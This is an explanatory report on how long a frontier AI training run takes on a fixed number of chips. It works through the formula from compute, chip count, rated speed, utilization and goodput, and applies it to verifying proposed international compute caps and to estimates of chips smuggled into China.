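# How long a frontier-scale AI training run takes on a fixed stock of chips

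## Why the length of a training run matters, and the formula for it

A training run is the long computation that turns an untrained neural network into a working AI model. For frontier models, meaning the largest and most capable of their day, it occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Its length depends on how much arithmetic the model needs, how many chips the developer has, and how much of the chips' rated speed goes to useful work. Developers calculate this length to plan their budgets. Governments may also need to calculate it if rival states ever agree not to train models above a certain size. Each state would want to know how quickly the other could break the agreement, because a three-month run leaves at most three months to find and stop it.

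### What happens during a run

A language model consists mostly of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each step, the training software takes a batch of text, runs the model to predict each token from the ones before it, and measures how far off the predictions were. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, applies those changes, and starts the next batch.

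*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) gives figures for a run of this kind. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. With batches of up to 16 million tokens, that makes roughly a million steps. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of ten H100s, the Nvidia data-center chip that Meta used. Meta ran the training on up to 16,000 of them. H100s are accelerators, processors built for the multiplications and additions that dominate AI work. Each accelerator handles a slice of the model and a slice of the batch. After every step, the chips exchange results so that they all begin the next step from the same parameters, and a chip that finishes early has to wait for the others.

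Researchers usually measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, warns that an estimate will be off by a factor of two if it counts a fused multiplication and addition as one FLOP. Chips often perform the two as a single instruction, but makers count it as two FLOP when they state a chip's speed. Engineers measure that speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The Llama 3 run took 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Nvidia rates one H100 at 989×10^12 FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training.

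Developers divide training into two stages. Pre-training, described above, is next-token prediction over an enormous body of text. Post-training then adjusts the same parameters so that the model follows instructions, matches human preferences, and gets better at particular skills such as coding. Both stages consume FLOP, so anyone giving a figure for "the run" has to say whether it covers one or both.

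### Why a verifier cares

A verifier is the state or institution that checks whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Ideally it would check what each side's models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so proposed agreements tend to limit computation instead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that the size of a pre-training run is a poor proxy for risk, since danger can also come from further training of an existing model or from running it. The proxy is still attractive for practical reasons. A large run needs many chips and a lot of power, and Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that such a run can leave evidence before the model is complete.

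Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. The institute is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be built safely. The treaty would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For models that already exist when it takes effect, it would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring. The 10^24 limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state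 of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal.

The draft also limits hardware, which it measures in H100-equivalents, the rated speed of chips of any kind relative to one H100. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, has to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Governments get 120 days from the treaty's start to find and register these clusters. The hardware limit supports the training limit because anyone who stays under it would need years to break the training limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast as 16-bit, and do useful work at half their rated speed.

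So a cap on computation gives a verifier time to detect a forbidden run, and how much time depends on how many chips the violator has. Detection after the run has produced a model "provides information, not a warning," in Daley's words. By then the owner can copy the trained parameters without anyone noticing and run them on consumer hardware, as Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI chips.

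Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, puts the requirement as an inequality: the delay before detection plus the delay before a response takes effect must be shorter than the time the secret program needs. In Gan's model the secret program is trying to catch up with a rival that has paused. For a single training run it only has to finish, and the condition becomes

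detection delay + response delay < T

where T is the length of the run. If a government needs 30 days to act on a finding, an 80-day run leaves it 50 days to make one.

Gan also finds that this window shrinks while an agreement is in force, because both sides keep adding chips. In the worked example, catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A rule requiring detection within ten months would be adequate at first but too slow by the second year. The downward trend is hard to dispute, but the exact figures deserve little weight because they rest on an assumed doubling of compute every six months and on other inputs that Gan calls illustrative.

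Caps of this kind remain proposals. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), which falls far short of limiting what either country may train. Researchers are still working on the groundwork for caps, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the two countries could cooperate on checking shared safety commitments.

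### The formula

The time a run takes is the work to do divided by the rate at which the chips do it:

**T = C / (N × P × U × G)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Length of the run | seconds | to be found |
| C | Total computation | FLOP | 5×10^25 |
| N | Number of chips | chips | 20,000 |
| P | Peak throughput, the maker's rated speed for one chip | FLOP/s per chip | 989×10^12 |
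| U | Utilization, the share of peak throughput that goes into computation the model needs while training is running | none | 0.40 |
| G | Goodput, the share of calendar time in which the run makes progress that it keeps | none | 0.90 |

The units in the formula are consistent. Multiplying the number of chips by FLOP/s per chip gives FLOP/s for the whole cluster, and U and G are fractions, so they don't change the unit. Dividing FLOP by FLOP/s gives seconds, and dividing by 86,400 converts seconds to days.

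U and G are easy to mix up. U describes how fully the chips are used while the run is going, and G accounts for the time when the run is stopped or repeating work that a failure wiped out. Some published utilization figures already average over the interruptions, so multiplying them by G counts the failures twice.

Apart from G, the formula is standard. Epoch AI rearranges it to estimate how much computation went into a model when the developer has not said, multiplying training time, number of chips, peak speed and utilization. The chapter *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* in *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), an online textbook from Google DeepMind, uses it to calculate training time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model needing 6.3×10^24 FLOP would take 44 days to train on 8,960 of Google's own accelerators, each rated at 4.59×10^14 FLOP/s, at 40 percent utilization. The chapter also notes that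 225 of these chips would have enough memory for the job but would need 1,752 days, almost five years, which is why developers assemble huge clusters mainly to shorten training.

A developer can calculate the length of its own run more easily by dividing the total number of tokens by the measured tokens per second, as Nvidia's benchmarking instructions describe. An outside verifier doesn't have that measurement and must calculate the rate from its components.

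### The reference run

This example assumes a run of 5×10^25 FLOP, about a third larger than Llama 3's, on 20,000 identical H100-class chips at one site with fast links between them. The utilization of 0.40 is within the 38 to 43 percent that Meta reported for Llama 3. The goodput of 0.90 is a working assumption for now.

The 20,000 chips have a combined rated speed of 1.98×10^19 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization, they do 7.9×10^18 useful FLOP/s while the run is going. Interruptions lower the average over calendar time to 7.1×10^18. Dividing 5×10^25 FLOP by this rate gives 7.0 million seconds, or **about 81 days**. Without the allowance for interruptions, the result would be 73 days. Both figures are normal for the industry. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* observes that runs rarely exceed six months, because beyond that the hardware and software risk going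 out of date before the model is finished.

How far can one trust the 81? The formula contains only multiplication and division, so a percentage error in any factor carries through to T at roughly the same size. For small errors,

ΔT/T ≈ ΔC/C − ΔN/N − ΔP/P − ΔU/U − ΔG/G

An estimate of C that is 10 percent too high makes T 10 percent too long. Errors in the factors below the line have slightly uneven effects. If utilization is 0.36, a tenth lower than assumed, the run takes 90 days, or 11 percent longer; at 0.44 it takes 74 days, or 9 percent shorter. The unevenness grows with the error. Halving U doubles the time, an increase of 100 percent, while doubling U reduces it by only 50 percent. Errors also compound. If all five factors were off by 10 percent in the direction that lengthens the run, it would take 136 days, and if all five were off the other way, it would take 50. In practice some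 errors will offset others, but no factor can safely be ignored just because its error is small.

The reference run would use fifty times the draft treaty's main limit of 10^24 FLOP, which it would pass after about 39 hours. Inspectors are unlikely to catch a cluster of this size before it breaks that limit, but they may hope to find the cluster, which is itself illegal if undeclared, before the run has gone much further. The treaty allows 120 days for registering clusters and up to 90 days between updates of the register, both longer than the 81-day run. Scher and colleagues' draft also provides for intelligence gathering and inspections of suspect sites, and they think governments could locate large data centers within days or weeks. They also mention a staged alternative under which every data center above 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to be declared within 40 days, about halfway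 through the reference run.

Multiplying N by T gives the total chip-hours a run needs, which does not depend on the number of chips. The reference run uses 39 million chip-hours, and reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 780,000. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of verification in which a data center accounts for what its chips have been doing until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. That threshold depends on P, U and G, as the 81-day figure does.

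Outsiders can know some of these factors much better than others. A chip's rated speed is on a public data sheet, but outsiders mostly have to guess the failure rate in someone else's data center. This report therefore examines each factor in turn, starting with the computation.

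## How much computation the run needs

C is the factor that an outsider can sometimes calculate almost exactly, using only the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it was trained on. Some developers publish both. When they don't, outsiders have to estimate C from the number of chips and how long they ran, so the estimate can't be used to work out the length of the run.

### Six operations per parameter per token

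Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. For each token, the chip multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. The forward pass, which computes predictions from the input, therefore takes two operations per parameter per token.

The backward pass then traces the error back through the layers. At each layer the software works out how a change in each parameter would alter the error, which tells it how to correct the parameters. It also works out how a change in each of the layer's inputs would alter the error, because it needs that to continue to the layer below. Each of these calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did, as Epoch AI explains, so the backward pass costs four operations per parameter. Applying the corrections takes a few more, but only once per batch. Spread over the 16 million tokens in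 one of Llama 3's larger batches, they come to almost nothing. The total is

**C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The 6ND rule estimates training computation as 6 × the number of parameters (N) × the number of training tokens (D). In the formula for T, N instead means the number of chips. For the largest Llama 3 model, the rule gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.79×10^25 FLOP. Meta reports 3.8×10^25.

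For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule should include only the parameters that are active for each token. The model's layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6×10^25 FLOP and a predicted run 18 times too long. A verifier who knows only how much storage a model's parameters take up can therefore set only an upper limit on C, which may be far too high.

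### What the rule leaves out

A language model also compares each token with the tokens before it, a step called attention. These comparisons involve no parameters, so the 6ND rule leaves them out. They take more computation as the context length grows, which is the amount of text the model handles at once.

The size of the omission is easy to estimate. A standard layer has about 12 × width² parameters, where the width is how many numbers represent one token inside the model. The forward pass through those parameters takes 24 × width² operations per token. Attention adds roughly 2 × context × width, provided the software skips comparisons with later tokens. Dividing one by the other gives

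extra computation for attention ≈ context / (12 × width)

The largest Llama 3 model has a width of 16,384. With a context of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of pre-training, attention adds 4 percent to the simple rule's estimate. At 131,072 tokens, the longest context the finished model accepts, it would add 67 percent. The simple rule works for Llama 3 because Meta lengthened the context only near the end of pre-training. Its estimate would be far too low for a run that used very long texts throughout.

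C also omits recomputation, but for a different reason. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often let the software discard some and calculate them again later. Recomputing everything would amount to a second forward pass, raising the total from six operations per parameter to eight. These extra operations keep the chips busy, but U, as defined earlier, covers only computation that the model requires. Recomputation therefore lowers U, and adding it to C as well would count it twice.

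C can also rise when distant groups of chips rarely combine their results, because the model may need more tokens to reach the same quality.

### Working back from chip-hours

For a model whose size or training data is secret, analysts rearrange the formula for T to solve for C. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database of AI models, OpenAI trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip rated at 125×10^12 FLOP/s, so at an assumed utilization of 0.3, the run used about 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

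Epoch AI's researchers prefer to count operations when they can, because developers often don't report utilization. Utilization in large runs is typically between 30 and 50 percent, so the choice of value can change the estimate by a factor of 1.7. Missing hardware details can matter more. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported a week of training on one V100 but not which number format they used, and Epoch AI estimates that the format could change the result fourfold.

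The method also can't test a duration estimate. Suppose an analyst knows that a run used 20,000 H100s for 81 days, with a goodput of 0.90. The analyst calculates 3.7×10^25 FLOP assuming a utilization of 0.3, or 6.2×10^25 assuming 0.5. Putting either figure back into the formula for T, with the same utilization, gives 81 days. Any other utilization would give 81 days too, because the analyst used that duration to calculate the FLOP, so the match is not evidence that the duration is right.

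This affects Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, one of the best-known figures in the field. Epoch AI based the estimate on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and classes it as speculative, meaning its 90 percent interval extends a factor of 31 in either direction. Properly testing the formula requires a separately reported duration and a value of C that comes either from parameters and tokens or from a developer's direct count of operations.

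### How the European Union counts

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can be classed as having "systemic risk", which brings extra obligations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a company to check whether it has passed this threshold either by working back from chip-hours or by counting operations from the model's design, using the factor of six for ordinary language models.

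The European Commission gives worked examples of each. One unnamed language model took 370,000 H100-hours, which at an assumed utilization of 50 percent comes to 6.5×10^23 FLOP. Another has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. The calculation uses the total of 10 trillion tokens, since repeated text takes as much computation as new text. All operations count equally whatever the number format, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may shorten the run but doesn't reduce C.

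According to one footnote, the factor of six applies when a model's parameter count is well above a twelfth of its context length. This looks like a mistake, because a model with a billion parameters would meet that condition even with a context of a billion tokens, where attention would take far more computation than everything else. The twelfth makes sense if the footnote meant the model's width instead of its parameter count, as in the formula for attention above.

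The guidelines' main use for a verifier is the line they draw around "training":

| Computation | Counts toward the 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
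| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs train this one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Recomputation to save memory | No |

Companies may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A company could report 8×10^24 FLOP in good faith when it had used 1.04×10^25, which is over the threshold. For the reference run, an underestimate of that size would leave 24 days of training uncounted.

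### Trials, failed attempts and post-training

Before a developer commits a cluster to a run lasting months, its researchers test the design at a smaller scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has called such experiments essential, and that companies use a lot of their total computing power to find out which training recipes work.

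In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that validation before one large training run now uses as much computation as training a whole model did 18 months earlier, according to a Chinese paraphrase in Wallstreetcn's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*. The headline instead compares all of OpenAI's computing power 18 months ago with a single run today, so the remark can support only a rough calculation.

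That calculation depends on how fast runs are growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, a run uses 11 times as much computation as one from 18 months before, and validation would use about 9 percent as much as the run it precedes, or 7 to 13 percent across the interval. For the reference run, that is about a week on the same chips. OpenAI's runs may have grown faster or slower than the trend, and validation is only part of the computation a laboratory uses for research.

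Failed attempts are harder to quantify because developers seldom publish them. When a run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint, the repeated work lowers G, so the formula already accounts for it. If the developer abandons a run and starts again from scratch, neither C nor G for the successful run includes the abandoned work.

Post-training used to add little computation to pre-training, but reinforcement learning has changed that. The model writes many attempted answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If the model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains on the best ten, the writing takes 200 units of computation and the training takes 60. Applying the 6ND rule to the ten chosen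 answers would count less than a quarter of the total. The European Commission also uses an example of 100 samples with ten kept to explain why companies must count discarded data.

There is little public evidence on the overall scale of reinforcement learning. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum post, suggests that the strongest models of late 2025, probably Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, may have used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. This is an informed guess. If it is right, the computation C calculated from parameters and pre-training tokens, and the training time T derived from it, are about half the true figures for these models.

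A verifier should include post-training in C, because the model isn't finished without it. The reference run's 5×10^25 FLOP should therefore cover both pre-training and post-training. C should exclude trials and abandoned runs. These would give inspectors more time if they took place after an agreement began, but a developer may have done them earlier or learned the recipe from published research. A deadline that allows time for them could therefore come too late.

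### Which C a verifier should use

The calculations so far derived C from a given model, but a verifier has to choose C for a model that doesn't exist yet. That choice affects the estimated training time more than any of the corrections above. The table shows how long the reference cluster would take for several candidate values of C, not how long the named models took to train.

| Target | C (FLOP) | Time on the reference cluster |
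|---|---|---|
| Main limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 39 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | 5 days |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 16 days |
| Reference run | 5×10^25 | 81 days |
| Upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models | 10^26 | 163 days |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 2.2 years |

A legal threshold is exact and is the right C for calculating when a run becomes a violation, but it is less useful for calculating when the run becomes dangerous, because technology keeps changing after legislators choose the number. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had asked for an update. Higher thresholds also become outdated. According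 to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI forecast about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80.

The largest current runs may be a more realistic target. As of July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was that of Grok 4, also from xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Secret runs may well be larger. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another forum post, guesses 1.3×10^27 FLOP for the biggest models of 2026. When developers disclose too little for either method of calculation, Epoch AI estimates a model's training computation from that of other models with similar scores on standard tests. This works best when the models' training methods are similarly efficient. If a developer's methods are more efficient, the estimate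 is too high because the model needed less computation to reach the same score.

Basing a deadline on the largest training runs is dangerous because doing so would overestimate the time a violator needs. Matching the largest run would take a violator with 20,000 chips more than two years, but the violator only needs a model good enough for its purpose, and the computation for that keeps falling. Size and ability are only loosely related. Transformer noted that Grok 4's pre-training used more data than any earlier model's, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Mixture-of-experts designs are one way to reduce the computation. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the gain at about threefold when an eighth of the parameters are active for each token and sixfold when a thirtieth are, compared with a model that uses all of them.

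The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic. *backslashN's Shortform* (BackslashN, 2026), a forum post from December, quotes the company as stating that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning and other post-training, and that many used considerably less. A commenter in the thread points out that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the very largest may have used more. Even so, most of the models Anthropic counts as frontier in 2026 used at most a fifth of the computation that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4. BackslashN thinks this is bad for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. That seems right, because reducing the required C either shortens the run or lets a smaller cluster finish it in the same time.

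A verifier should therefore base its deadline on the smallest C that could plausibly produce the kind of model the agreement is meant to prevent, and revise that figure at least once a year. If the computation needed for some capability halved every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the 81-day run would take 41 days after one year and 20 after two on the same chips.

The reference run's 5×10^25 FLOP is a reasonable choice for late 2026. It is half of Anthropic's upper limit and about 15 times what DeepSeek-V3 needed. The cluster could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in five days. If the agreement is supposed to prevent even models like that, as the draft treaty would, inspectors would have to find the chips before training started.

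## Counting the chips and their rated speed

N × P, the number of chips times the rated speed of each, is the most arithmetic that a cluster could do each second. Chip makers publish P, but Nvidia lists several speeds for each chip, and the highest for the H100 is four times the one used for the reference run. A cluster's owner can count the chips working on a run, but published estimates of N for undeclared chips span a factor of five or more.

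### Reading a data sheet

Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8. The reference run uses 989 teraFLOP/s. These figures differ because of the number format and a feature called sparsity. One teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, and one petaFLOP/s is 1,000 teraFLOP/s.

A chip uses 16 bits for each number in the BF16 format, eight in FP8 and four in FP4. Fewer bits mean less precision. BF16 has 128 values between one power of two and the next, while the more precise of the H100's two FP8 formats has eight. But FP8 takes half the storage of BF16 and runs twice as fast, according to Nvidia's 2022 description of the H100's design. Training software can use FP8 where the loss of precision does little harm and 16-bit arithmetic elsewhere, so an "FP8 run" usually does only part of its work at the FP8 speed.

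Sparsity is a feature that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, halving the computing time if two of every four parameters are zero. Nvidia's "sparse" ratings count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. According to Nvidia's 2021 data sheet for the A100, the H100's predecessor, the feature helps more when running a finished model than when training one. The 6ND rule counts every operation of an ordinary model, so P should be the "dense" rating, which assumes no skipping. In an early Nvidia data sheet for the H100, a footnote gives the speeds without sparsity as half those shown.

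With the correct rating of 989 teraFLOP/s, the reference run takes 81 days. Reading the wrong line would cut the estimate to 41 days with the sparse BF16 figure, or 20 with the sparse FP8 figure. The number 1,979 is especially easy to misread because it is both the sparse BF16 rating and the dense FP8 rating. An analyst who used the wrong line to work backward from chip-hours to C would overestimate the computation by a factor of two or four.

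For newer chips, halving the sparse rating doesn't always give the dense speed. It works in BF16 for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, which Nvidia rates at 360 petaFLOP/s sparse. That is 5 petaFLOP/s per chip sparse and 2.5 dense. In FP4, however, the rack is rated at 1,440 petaFLOP/s sparse and 1,080 dense, so halving the sparse figure would understate the dense speed by a third. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX B300, an eight-chip server, gives both figures for one format and only the sparse figure for others, with the explanation in footnotes.

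Journalists also mix up dense and sparse speeds. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* compares the older B200's dense BF16 speed of 2.25 petaFLOP/s with the B300's sparse speed of 5. This makes the B300 look more than twice as fast, but its dense speed is 11 percent higher.

Comparisons between chip generations can mislead when they use different number formats. Nvidia advertises the H100 as about six times as fast as the A100, but that compares FP8 arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100. With the same 16-bit format on both, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast.

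The table gives dense speeds in teraFLOP/s per chip. The last column shows how long the reference run would take on 20,000 of each chip in BF16, at the same utilization and goodput.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Reference run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | – | – | 258 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM version) | 989 | 1,979 | – | 81 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 36 |
| Nvidia B300, in the GB300 rack | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 32 |
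| Nvidia Rubin (preliminary) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 20 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 750 | – | – | about 107 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | – | about 1,000 | – | – |

The B200's FP8 and FP4 speeds are the totals in Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) divided by the server's eight chips. Nvidia gives the Rubin figures as upper limits that may change. The H100's speed depends on the version, and the NVL version reaches only 835 teraFLOP/s in BF16.

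The Huawei rows are less certain because they rest on comparisons with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the 910C at about a third of the B200's speed on paper. That figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, in which the 910C reaches about three quarters of an H100's speed. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip and rates it at roughly half an H100. The table assumes that this rating is for 8-bit speed, so the two H100 ratios don't show that the older 910C is faster.

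### Matching utilization to the format

U is a share of P, so both must refer to the same number format. Suppose a run that does much of its arithmetic in FP8 gets 600 teraFLOP/s of useful work out of each H100. That is 61 percent of the BF16 rating or 30 percent of the FP8 rating, and multiplying either rating by its own percentage gives the correct rate. At that rate, the reference run would take 54 days. Mixing the formats would wrongly give 27 days (the FP8 rating with 61 percent) or 107 days (the BF16 rating with 30 percent).

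Scher and colleagues' treaty calculation for 16 H100s also uses a different number format from the reference run. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, or about 990 useful teraFLOP/s per chip, while the reference run assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, or 396 teraFLOP/s. Under the treaty calculation's assumptions, the reference run would take about 32 days instead of 81 with the same chips and goodput. A verifier who assumes BF16 when the other side can train well in FP8 will therefore overestimate the time available.

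### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Countries and companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, the usual method divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. An A100 counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents and a B200 as 2.3. Using BF16 speeds instead gives the same ratios for these chips.

For Rubin, the ratio depends heavily on the format. One chip equals 4.0 H100s in BF16 and 8.8 in FP8. Some analysts use INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers, for chips that lack FP8. Nvidia has cut back INT8 in its newest designs, so a Rubin equals only about an eighth of an H100 in that format. An agreement that limits H100-equivalents therefore has to specify the format. Under a limit of 16, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, an owner could keep three Rubin chips in one cluster if the definition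 used BF16 but only one if it used FP8.

The conversion also leaves out a chip's memory capacity, its memory bandwidth, and the speed of its links to other chips. Three A100s count as slightly less than one H100, but together they have three times its memory and almost twice its memory bandwidth. Rubin, by contrast, counts as 8.8 H100s in FP8 but has the memory of only 3.6 and the link speed of four. Nvidia's H800, made for the Chinese market, counts as a full H100 because it has the same rated speed, even though its links are slower.

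These omissions matter because a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data. The H100-equivalent can stand in for N × P, but U has to account for the waiting time, and the right value may differ for each kind of chip. Poor software can also slow a chip without lowering its rating, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

People disagree about whether many slow chips can replace fewer fast ones. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that China already has enough computing power for frontier AI, because AI is a parallel problem and developers can simply use more chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents but objects that a single total is an incomplete measure. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives Huang some support. It describes a Huawei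 system that links 384 Ascend 910Cs, about five times as many chips as Nvidia puts in a rack, which more than makes up for the slower chips. Huang is therefore right on rated speed alone, but how much of that speed is achieved in training depends on U.

### What counts as a fixed stock

A fixed stock means that no new chips arrive during the run. If chips were added, a T calculated from the starting count would be too long. The reference run needs 1.63 million chip-days. If the owner added 10,000 chips after 30 days, the run would use 600,000 chip-days before the addition and the remaining 1.03 million in the next 34 days, finishing on day 64 instead of day 81. A fixed stock can still shrink, because chips break and the owner can't replace them.

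N is the number of chips working on the run, which is usually far below the number owned. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing power. Their sample disclosure, which uses invented figures, assigns 64 percent to research that makes models more capable, including experiments and data generation as well as training. Another 19 percent goes to serving customers, 7 percent is idle, and the rest goes to safeguards, other research and customer use that feeds back into training.

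If a laboratory with 100,000 H100s divided them this way and gave half of the 64 percent to a single run, N would be 32,000 and the reference run would take 51 days. An outsider who assumed that the run used all 100,000 chips would predict 16 days.

Dean and Larsen's 7 percent idle share includes spare chips, racks that haven't started work, and downtime. The spares and unused racks should be subtracted from N, but G already covers downtime, so subtracting the full 7 percent would count downtime twice.

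A covert cluster has no paying customers, and its owner may have done the experiments earlier. An estimate of N based on a commercial laboratory's habits would then be too low, and the predicted run too long. A verifier is safer assuming that the run uses every chip except a few spares.

### How many undeclared chips there might be

The most detailed public estimate of chips outside official view covers those smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

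Epoch AI's researchers estimated this total in two ways. They first added up cases from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted the doubtful allegations and scaled up the result to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that about a quarter of the volume had been discovered, with a possible range of 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, they multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely volume per seller and got 700,000. For both estimates, they drew the uncertain inputs at random many times to obtain a range, then combined the two results.

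The blended interval is probably too narrow. The two methods separately give ranges of 180,000 to 1.6 million and 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging random draws from both shrinks the spread, but the methods aren't fully independent, since several cases appear in both sets of evidence. The estimate also depends on the detection rate, which is close to a guess.

Earlier estimates agree with this one, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates share some assumptions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A ChinaTalk analyst extended that work through 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also borrowed from the CNAS model.

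Evidence since April could lower or raise Epoch AI's tally. The second-largest item, about 111,000 H100-equivalents, consists of 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't locate when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the company's chips. Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that none of them reached China. Grunewald also cites reporting on separate deals that allegedly brought in about 240,000 chips, though these may overlap with cases already counted.

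The newest estimate is higher still. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10.2 kilowatts and an eight-chip B200 server up to 14.3, so as a rough conversion, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s and 1.9 million if they were all B200s. Both numbers would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and other equipment. The estimate covers most of a year more than Epoch AI's, so the two don't contradict each other, but it makes the low end of Epoch AI's range hard to believe for late 2026.

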